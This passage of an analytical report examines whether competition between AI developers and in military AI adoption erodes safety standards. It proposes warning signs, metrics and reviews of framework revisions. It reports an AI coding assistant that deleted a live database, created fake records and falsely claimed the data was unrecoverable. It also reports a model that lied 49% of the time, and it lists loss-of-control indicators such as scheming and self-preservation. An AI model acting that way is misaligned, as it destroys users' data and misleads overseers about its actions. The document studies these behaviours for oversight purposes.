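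The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that daily users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. The Navy has since adopted the same position on speed and alignment. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI surge is a reckless, unviable defense strategy* objects that the Pentagon measures success by adoption instead of reliability. This objection is mostly fair, although Hegseth also asked for measures of mission impact, and an unreliable system should do badly on those.

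Khlaaf and West had argued nine months before the memo that claims about an AI race were lowering the safety thresholds that defence systems must meet. They reason that no one can judge whether a system is safe enough without first deciding how much risk is acceptable. The engineer Chauncey Starr helped to develop this approach for nuclear power during the Cold War. He proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks of everyday life. He thought experts should estimate the risks and a democratic society should decide which ones to accept.

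No such decision exists for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap themselves, using a supposed race with China to justify accepting more risk. General tests of a model's abilities then replace tests for a specific job. Under one established engineering scale, a safety system in the strictest class may fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed, and one in the loosest class at most once in ten. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies' safety frameworks set no comparable limits. They expect military systems to fail more often and be easier to attack as a result, which could weaken the United States against China.

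Their best evidence is that American engineers developed strict risk limits during a real nuclear arms race. Some of their technical claims have held up less well, such as that neural networks cannot solve tasks unlike their training data, but the question of who should set the threshold doesn't depend on those claims. Hegseth's memo strongly supports part of their argument, because he explicitly accepts more risk on the grounds that military AI is a race. The memo doesn't show how much testing has changed in practice, or that he is wrong about which risk is greater.

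Delay can lead to deaths. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* describes the reasoning behind the policy, which is that adversaries are adopting AI too, so a slow military may be less ready to fight and less able to deter an attack. Suppose a new missile-warning system would save 20 lives a month during a war, and three more months of testing would catch a flaw that has a 10% chance of killing 100 people. Waiting would then lead to 60 deaths and prevent 10 on average. In peacetime, the same delay might lead to no deaths at all.

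The right amount of testing depends on what the system does and when the military needs it. Hegseth told staff to approach risk decisions "as if we were at war", and applied this to a department that uses AI for everything from office work to combat operations. He did not estimate the danger of delay or of misaligned systems. A quick review may be reasonable for a tool that summarises meetings, but that does not justify a quick review of a tool that helps choose targets.

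### Pressure on a supplier that refused

Hegseth also wanted suppliers to remove restrictions on how the military could use their models. His memo gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Under a July 2025 contract, Anthropic's Claude became the first frontier model approved for classified networks. The contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the department asked Anthropic to waive both restrictions, and Anthropic refused.

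On 27 February 2026, three days after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out the company's technology within six months. Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and did so on 5 March. The designation barred Anthropic's products from the department and its contracts. The Center for AI Safety reports that Hegseth also threatened to stop military contractors from doing business with Anthropic, even outside defence work, a step the center considers beyond the department's authority.

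The department argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might interfere with its operations. A federal appeals court accepted this argument by two votes to one in September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). There is also a democratic argument that elected governments should decide which lawful operations an army carries out, and that a software company shouldn't have a veto.

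But the department had signed a contract containing these limits. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the department had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) covers that case, which involved a separate designation under a different law. Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider its September decision, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

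Whatever the courts decide, other AI companies have seen what can happen when one refuses a large customer. The department could put this much pressure on Anthropic partly because OpenAI, Google and xAI were available to replace it. Similarly, a garage that fails too many cars can lose drivers to other garages. Competition did not remove every limit, though. OpenAI amended its own agreement with the department and said the new terms prohibited domestic surveillance, although sceptics thought the wording was vague enough to allow some.

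The dispute also showed how hard it can be to stop using a model. The department had planned to remove Claude by the end of August but missed that date because several systems contained it, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report citing the BBC. One of those systems was Maven, which Palantir operates and the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence. In September, officials were still moving classified work to other models, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

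By mid-October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, was saying that the replacement was complete and had caused no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir has an interest in making its systems look adaptable, but if Sankar is right, changing suppliers was slow but not very harmful. Hegseth's memo also requires modular designs, which should make the next change easier. However, the department replaced one advanced model with others. If it found a flaw that all of them shared, it might have to go back to working without AI, which could be much harder.

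### Loosening oversight on a schedule

Utah has taken another approach, giving an AI system more freedom in stages. In October 2026, the state let Nolla Health use AI to issue new prescriptions for acne, as Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. The pilot is one of three new medical AI pilots in the state, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

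The invented insurer shortened its reviews because a competitor was moving faster. Nolla can't decide alone to shorten its reviews for that reason. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with its partners, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires the company to follow its approved safety protocol throughout the 12-month pilot. Nolla can ask for changes, but all the parties have to sign them, so any loosening of the protocol leaves a written record.

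The agreement also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. In the payoff example, firms had more reason to skip a review when customers bore part of the loss from a failure, and Utah's rule keeps more of that loss with the company.

This schedule can miss rare errors. If physicians find no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be almost 3%, because a system with that rate would get through 100 patients without a serious error about 5% of the time. After 500 patients without one, the rate could still be about 0.6% by the same calculation. Rarer errors would probably appear only once physicians were checking a sample, when they could miss them. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but a drug that can kill at the wrong dose would need many more fully reviewed cases.

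Publishing a schedule doesn't make each step safe either. If physicians found serious errors and Nolla moved to the next stage anyway, that would weaken its safeguards, even if the move was on schedule.

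## Which signs would reveal a race that is eroding safety?

Utah's officials can check Nolla's actions against a protocol that the company signed. People watching AI developers seldom have such a clear standard, and they can't see most of the decisions that matter. They have to rely on signs, as military analysts do when they study foreign armies.

### What intelligence analysts do

After the Second World War, American analysts developed a method called indications and warning to spot preparations for an attack. Analysts list the steps an enemy would probably take before attacking, such as moving troops, building up weapons, cancelling soldiers' leave or moving fuel towards the border, and then look for evidence of each one. *Warning Intelligence* (1987) is a short account of the method by Cynthia Grabo, who worked on strategic warning for the US Department of Defense for 30 years.

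*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) distinguishes an indicator, which is something to watch for, from an indication, which is evidence that it is happening. "A developer shortens its safety tests" would be an indicator, and a tester's statement that she got four days to test instead of three weeks would be an indication of it.

An army may cancel leave because it is about to attack or because it is holding an exercise. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, addresses this kind of ambiguity in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He tells analysts to start by listing every explanation they can think of, preferably in a group with different perspectives, because people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. They then make a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side.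 The best evidence has high "diagnosticity", meaning it helps to distinguish between the explanations. A fever has low diagnosticity because it shows that a patient is ill but is consistent with dozens of diseases.

Suppose a developer used to test each model for six weeks but tested its latest for only two. A simple version of Heuer's table might look like this:

| Evidence | A race is eroding standards | The developer has better tests | Testing has become too expensive |
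|---|---|---|---|
| Testing took two weeks instead of six | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| The company set the launch date before testing began | Likely | Quite likely | Quite likely |
| The cut came days after a rival announced a model | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| The developer dropped cheap tests as well as expensive ones | Likely | Possible | Unlikely |
| The shorter tests still catch flaws that staff planted in a trial model | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |

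The number of days is the easiest of these facts to find, but all three explanations predict it. The trial with planted flaws separates erosion from adaptation much better, but only the developer or someone with close access could run it. The trial can't show why a developer cut its tests, so an observer would also want to know when the cut happened.

Dhami et al. (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use Heuer's technique or not, and found only mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The analysts who had learned the technique also skipped some of its steps. The technique is still useful for a watchlist because it requires observers to write down the innocent explanations before they start looking.

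### A warning scale for AI behaviour

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, apply the indications and warning method to loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system. They propose seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. Their warning scale runs from level 0, with no sign of any indicator, to level 5, where people have lost control and the harm is widespread. Level 1 covers behaviour that researchers have seen only in experiments. Isolated incidents in real use raise the level to 2, and consistent patterns across several products or uses raise it to 3.

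A watchlist for races could use a similar scale. The level could rise when a developer cuts a safeguard after a rival catches up, and again when other developers cut the same one.

The framework covers rival explanations less thoroughly. In one of its cases, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database, created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat the fake records and the false claim as an attempt to hide the mistake. But the assistant might have created the records only to get the software working again, and its claim might have been an error. Heuer would have wanted evidence that distinguished between these explanations.

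The framework also watches how AI systems behave, whereas a race erodes standards through the decisions of companies. That requires a different list.

### The signs

The table brings together signs that follow from the models and studies of competition with others that developers and researchers have proposed:

| Family | What an observer would see | Who can observe it | How early it moves | Innocent explanations |
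|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | The gap between the leading developers narrows | Anyone, for released models | Before any cut | The tests have become too easy to separate good models |
| Conditions | More developers come close to the leader | Anyone | Before any cut | The market is growing, and one more rival may add little pressure |
| Conditions | Bonuses, contracts or funding depend on a release date | Staff, investors and sometimes courts | Before testing begins | Most large products need a launch date |
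| Conduct | Testing before release takes fewer days | Staff, and outside testers for their own part | Weeks before release | Tests are faster, or the model is a small update |
| Conduct | Outside testers get less time or weaker access | The testers, if their contracts let them speak | Weeks before release | Computing power is scarce, or the developer is worried about leaks |
| Conduct | The safety report comes out after the model | Anyone | On release day | The model is a small update, or the report needed corrections |
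| Conduct | Releases follow closely after a rival's | Anyone | On release day | Chance, or a conference that both companies attend |
| Conduct | Safety work gets a smaller share of staff or computing power | Staff and auditors | Months before release | The company grew, or safety staff joined product teams |
| Rules | A developer loosens a written rule or adds a competitor clause | Anyone who keeps the old versions | Often before practice changes | The old rule was unclear or unworkable |
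| Security | More people can reach the model weights, or hired hackers break in more easily | Staff, auditors and the hired hackers | Before a theft | The company has more staff, or the hackers have become better |
| People | Safety staff leave faster than other staff | Staff, and outsiders in part | Before or after a cut | Competitors pay more, or staff have just been able to sell shares |
| People | Staff object to a decision about safety | Staff first, the public perhaps later | Soon after the decision | The dispute is really about something else |
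| Language | Leaders cite a rival as the reason for a decision | Anyone, for public statements | Before or with the decision | They want investment, subsidies or lighter regulation |

Competitive conditions usually change before developers' conduct does, but they show only how much pressure developers are under. Conduct is better evidence of erosion, though much of it is visible only to insiders, and the first precautions developers cut will probably be ones outsiders can't see.

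### Measuring the pressure

Observers usually measure the gap between developers with test scores. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this can go wrong with MMLU, a multiple-choice test. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 had scored 86.4% by 2023, but later models gained only a few more points. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. Two developers can therefore get similar scores on such a test even when one is far ahead.

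Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single index to get round this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. If a rival's model scored 156, nobody could say with confidence which company was ahead. Which company leads can also depend on the subject. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score and led in mathematics but not in software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. These scores don't cover models that developers keep to themselves, and the gap between those may be quite different.

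Counting close rivals is easier but probably less useful. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models firms that gain market share by releasing first. Each additional firm moves releases earlier, but by less than the previous firm did. This fits the evidence from Chile, where the first new competitor caused most of the damage.

### Measuring what developers do

A count of testing days needs a fixed starting point, such as the day testers receive the version that the public will get. Otherwise a developer can report six weeks of testing when testers spent most of that time on an earlier version. The size of the release also matters, since a minor update needs less testing than a new model.

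The access that outside testers get matters as much as the time they have. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post from 2024, contrasts shallow access, where testers use much the same model as the public, with Google DeepMind's practice of letting outside groups turn its safety filters down or off. Testers with shallow access can easily miss a dangerous ability that users, who have more time, later find. A week of testing without the filters might therefore be more useful than a month with them.

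The public may learn little even when an outside evaluator has close access to a developer. Anthropic let METR assess how much AI was speeding up its research, and AP (2026) reported the main result, that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but it shows that competition can lead a company to withhold the evidence observers need to judge competition's effects. METR had at least negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

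Test results are hard to compare over time because the tests change. EleutherAI, an AI research group, found support for its prediction that newer audits uncover more misbehaviour in the same system. A rise in reported problems could therefore mean that audits have improved. EleutherAI recommends preserving old audits to run on new models, and running new audits on old models. This would also help show whether a developer's shorter tests were as good as its longer ones.

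Release dates are public, but it is easy to read too much into them. Qi predicts that competing firms will release models at nearly the same time, and cites four frontier models that supposedly appeared "within six days" in November 2025. By the paper's own dates, the releases took longer, running from 17 to 24 November, or from 12 November if the first stage of OpenAI's release is counted.

Some clustering of release dates would happen by chance. Suppose five developers each release a model every 60 days, on unrelated dates. The chance that a particular rival's release falls within three days of a given developer's is 7 in 60, or about 12%. With four rivals, the chance that at least one does is 39%. A company moving its launch forward after a rival's announcement, while some of its safety tests were unfinished, would be much stronger evidence that competition is eroding safety.

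Safety's share of staff and money can mislead in a different way. If a developer's budget doubles while safety's share falls from 10% to 8%, its spending on safety rises by 60%. Whether that is enough depends on how much safety work the new models need, so an observer should record both the share and the amount.

Ten resignations from a safety team are hard to interpret without knowing how many people were on the team and how quickly other staff were leaving. The reasons people give are more useful, especially if several people who left separately all say the company dropped the same test. Someone who gives up valuable shares to speak freely is more credible than someone with nothing to lose, but can still be wrong.

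### Measuring talk about a race

Leaders talk about races for many reasons, so counting the word "race" is not enough to show that competition is eroding safety. The count may also rise just because people are talking more about AI. If a company's leaders mentioned a race in 20 of 1,000 public statements last year and in 40 of 4,000 this year, the count doubled even though the share of statements mentioning a race fell from 2% to 1%.

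Why leaders mention a race matters more than how often they do. They may be describing a race, warning against one, or using one to justify a decision. Hassabis and Amodei were warning about a race when they said they would favour a pause if everyone else paused. Pete Hegseth was using one to justify a decision when he told Pentagon staff to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed. These uses should be counted separately, since a company can sincerely warn about a race while taking part in it.

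A company's justification is the best evidence when it is specific. Qi quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that the company dropped its promise to pause because holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued. His statement connects competition to a particular rule. Qi also reports that Sam Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI in December 2025 after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on major tests, and moved resources away from planned products. That is strong evidence of a race, but it doesn't show that OpenAI lowered a safety standard.

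How much a statement reveals also depends on its audience. A chief executive who tells politicians that the country must win may be asking for subsidies, but one who tells staff to skip a review because a rival is close has little reason to exaggerate. Outsiders usually hear only the public statements. To limit bias, two people could sort the statements separately, with speaker and company names removed, and check how often they agree.

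Talk about a race can also help cause one, because a developer that hears a rival's speeches may expect the rival to cut back on safety and then do the same. An increase in such talk may therefore be worth responding to even before anyone's conduct has changed.

### Why computing power misleads

Computing power is a poor measure of how fast AI developers are moving, but many proposals for tracking AI development rely on it. It is relatively easy to verify because chips, buildings and electricity are hard to hide. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

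In December 2026, Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* revealed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some of the most advanced, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outside estimates had generally been too high. An observer who looked only for training runs above that size would have missed most of these models.

Tracking a developer's chips can miss gains in capability, mainly because training methods keep improving. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that better software lets a developer reach the same capability with less computing power, or a higher capability with the same amount. If a developer's methods become four times as efficient in a year, it can use the same number of chips to train a model that would have needed four times as many the year before, and an observer who watches only the chips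 will see no change.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, considers this bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computer clusters, since smaller ones may be enough to train a dangerous model. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for the very strongest Claude models to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Large clusters may therefore still be necessary for the most advanced work, at least for now.

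Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to pace development using pretraining loss instead. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It falls when a developer finds better methods for that stage, which the number of chips doesn't capture. But it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and act as an assistant.

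Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's figures for three OpenAI models in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss set just below 0.902 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic calculated the scores itself and didn't test every model the same way, so small differences mean little, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is hard to dismiss.

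The measure of pace an observer chooses can also determine whether they report a dramatic acceleration or a modest one. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did between 2022 and 2025, with no equivalent acceleration in measures of capability.

Kaplan would instead combine a measure of the finished model's capability, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also gives the last two at least as much weight as the usual performance scores. The monitoring tests are the most relevant to erosion, because a developer that doubles its speed could also double its testing staff, so pace alone doesn't show whether safety work is keeping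 up.

Computing power is more informative when observers know what a company uses it for. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how developers divide their computing power among different uses, how much AI research AI itself performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, go further. They would have companies log the purpose and computing time of every job, and an independent auditor would check the totals. They think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough to check how much computing power goes into making models more capable, but if safety research gets only a few percent of the total, a company could end it entirely and the change could be hidden by an error of six percentage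 points.

### How far one sign should change an opinion

Suppose a race eroded safety standards in 100 of 500 model releases. Before looking at any signs, the chance of erosion in a given release is then 20%. Suppose also that testing became shorter in 80% of the releases with erosion and in 40% of the others. These numbers are invented, since nobody has counted real cases.

Developers would then have shortened testing for 80 of the 100 releases with erosion and 160 of the 400 without it. An observer who learns that a developer shortened its tests should put the chance of erosion at 80 out of 240, or 33%. Shorter testing is twice as common when there is erosion, but erosion is still less likely than not because most releases had none.

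A second sign that is just as informative, and linked to the first only through erosion, would appear in 64 of the 80 remaining releases with erosion (80%) and in 64 of the 160 without it (40%). The chance of erosion in a release with both signs rises to 50%.

The conclusion depends heavily on the starting estimate. If erosion occurred in only 5% of releases, the same two signs would raise the chance of erosion to 17%, but if it occurred in 40%, they would raise it to 73%. Two honest observers can therefore agree about every sign and still disagree about whether to warn of erosion. It helps if they publish their starting estimates. They can also agree on low-effort responses when the probability is low, such as asking the developer to explain why it shortened a test, and save more demanding ones for stronger evidence.

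### Why signs that come together add less

The signs are often connected, so an observer might count a single decision several times. For example, if a company brings its launch forward by a month, that can shorten the tests, delay the safety report, put the release close to a rival's and anger the safety staff.

Suppose the second sign is a late safety report. On its own, it is as informative as a shorter test, since it also appears in 80% of releases with erosion and 40% of those without. But a rushed launch often causes both signs, so among releases with shorter tests, the report is late in 90% of those with erosion and 75% of those without. Both signs then appear in 72 releases with erosion and 120 without, so the chance of erosion rises from 33% to only 37.5%, instead of 50%.

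The mistake gets worse as the number of signs grows. An observer who wrongly treated five such signs as unconnected would raise their estimate from 20% to 89%. The loss of control framework has a similar weakness, because one criterion for its second-highest warning level is three or more indicators in a single case. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues link behaviour like the database deletion to deception, self-preservation and scheming. If the assistant wasn't trying to hide anything, all three readings of that one incident are wrong.

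A good watchlist should include signs with different causes and sources. A tester's account of a shorter deadline and a late safety report may both result from the same rushed launch. A failed security test six months earlier is less likely to result from that launch, so it would add more to the evidence that a race is eroding safety.

The absence of a sign is also evidence, but only if observers could have noticed the sign. In the example, a developer that didn't shorten its tests would have an 8% chance of erosion, down from 20%. But if outsiders hear about only half of all shortened tests, hearing nothing should lower their estimate only to 16%. A developer can reassure outsiders much more by letting them check its testing dates than by asking them to assume that no news is good news.

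## What do the signs show for AI companies today?

Several groups track some of these signs at AI companies. They know much more about the companies' published rules than about the testing and security behind them.

### What companies changed in their rules

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Seven of the developers had published more than one version, and Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions in detail. Zhu split each framework into separate commitments and traced what happened to all 710 of them, including newly added ones.

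Apart from purely stylistic edits, a change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who was responsible, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result. Replacing "must" with "may" therefore counted as a material change.

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog, would learn about each material change. A change was announced if the account identified it and its direction, partially announced if the account pointed only to the commitment or its general topic, and silent if the account did neither. This gives a strict and a lenient rate:

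strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Companies had published an account of the changes for eight of the twelve pairs. Of the 392 material changes in those eight pairs, 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 64%, and the lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 30%. Anyone could find these changes by comparing the two versions line by line, but a reader who relied on the company's summary would have missed them.

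Across all twelve pairs, companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 75% of these, they weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a nonbinding section. The table shows the larger revisions:

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict silent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 (2024) | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
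| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, first to second version (2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 (2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments. If all of them counted as improvements, weakenings would make up 48% of all material changes. That assumption is probably too generous, since a company can add a vague promise while removing a precise one, but the frameworks did gain content as well as lose it. A count also doesn't measure how much each change matters, because a promise to pause and a minor reporting duty could each count as one commitment.

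Google DeepMind loosened one of its thresholds with a small edit. The threshold used to apply to a model "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" of AI progress. The new wording is only "from historical rates", which leaves no number to check against, yet the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Organisations left weakenings unmentioned more often than strengthenings (70% against 52% on the strict measure). If the staff who write changelogs were simply overlooking details, they should have missed both about equally often. Organisations may prefer to talk about what they have added, but Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything, because the staff may just be enthusiastic about the new material.

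Anthropic has published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, its February 2026 rewrite. Companies also replaced nine files without giving them a new version number, and two of those replacements contained material changes.

The study's main weakness is that language models did much of the coding. Anthropic's Claude made the first pass, and Zhu then reviewed the doubtful cases. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments, and their codes closely matched Zhu's on whether each commitment had become weaker or stronger. The codes matched much less closely on whether the company had announced the change. Agreement there was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the usual minimum for even a tentative conclusion is 0.667.

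Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was fully or only partially announced, which affects the 64% but not the 30%. But Zhu had earlier moved 84 changes from silent to partially announced after rechecking them, so the 30% also depends on careful reading. No other person coded the changes independently, and all the AI coders came from one of the companies under study. The finding that most changes weakened commitments is more reliable than either rate of silence.

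### What the scorecards measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from established risk management, including practice in aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have promised much more by adopting what was already in one another's frameworks.

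Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits. Stelling and colleagues think low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored companies' promises rather than their actions, and did so before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. A single set of scores can't show whether standards are falling, but the researchers also found that companies had weakened some commitments without a clear justification.

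The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than written rules. The institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where 4 is an A and 0 is an F.

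The table compares these results with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and with the grades from December 2025:

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | C+ | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | C+ | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | C | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | D | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 (F) | D | 0.88 (D-) |
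| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | D | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | D | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 (F) |

Whether AI companies appear to be getting better or worse on safety depends on the starting date. Six of the seven companies in the July 2025 index scored higher a year later, and only xAI scored lower. But between December 2025 and July 2026, four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose. The index also grew from 33 indicators in an earlier edition to 37, so a small change such as Anthropic's isn't evidence that the company itself changed.

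The reviewers' comments reveal more than the averages. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. They also marked companies down for things that have little to do with a race to release first, such as some kinds of military work.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, and that four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. A company that reveals little can therefore score badly even if its undisclosed safety practices are good. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises developers of open-weight models, whose customers can build in their own safety controls.

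### Gaps between the rule and the practice

The Midas Project looks for cases where a company doesn't follow its own framework. Two of its best-known cases are the dispute over safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex and xAI's release of a coding model that broke the company's limit on dishonesty. Gallagher adds that OpenAI announced in its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex that it was "activating associated safeguards", then acknowledged on a later page that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

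In the second, xAI's framework didn't link the limit to any particular safeguard, as the Future of Life Institute found. The company later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time on the MASK test. That was just within the limit, but a model that lies 49% of the time is hardly safer than one that lies 51% of the time.

In the third case, on 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance".

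When the Midas Project asked about this, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the earlier evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further safety evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, which would mean the public used it for a week before Google announced it.

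Gallagher's inference is plausible but unproven. If Google did run the extra evaluations, it may have followed the substance of its rule without giving outsiders a way to check. The three cases also can't show how common breaches are, because the Midas Project searches for violations and nobody has published a count of releases in which companies kept all their promises.

Anthropic came first in both scorecards, but neither revealed a large gap in its protection against biological weapons. Its filters are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build such weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for contractors' chats from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with this protection, until April 2026.

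For eleven months, Anthropic's safeguards covered less than outsiders would have assumed. This was not erosion, because the contractors' chats had never had the protection. Anthropic disclosed the gap in a Risk Report in August 2026, about ten weeks after the Future of Life Institute had stopped collecting evidence. An observer who counts reported failures may judge a company that publishes its failures more harshly than one that keeps quiet about them.

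### How long outsiders get to test

The public record of testing times is patchy. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers much less time, and Axios reported the same trend among outside testers in July 2026. Both reports rely on testers' accounts, not a record that covers every release.

The depth of testing can change separately from the time allowed for it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave OpenAI the best grade for risk assessment in 2026, partly because it worked with a variety of outside testers. A company could use more testers and give each less time.

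METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before the model's release in June, and described the tests as preliminary. It used 38 of its hardest software tasks, a deliberately minimal set meant to find the limit of the model's abilities quickly. The tasks were too easy to find that limit, and Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR could conclude only that the results were consistent with steady progress, and that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

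METR said it would need more hard, ready-to-use tasks, so extra days with the model would not have been enough. Testing had become less informative because the existing tests were too easy for the model, which can happen even when a company has no close rival. Competition can worsen the problem if companies release new models faster than testers can write new tasks.

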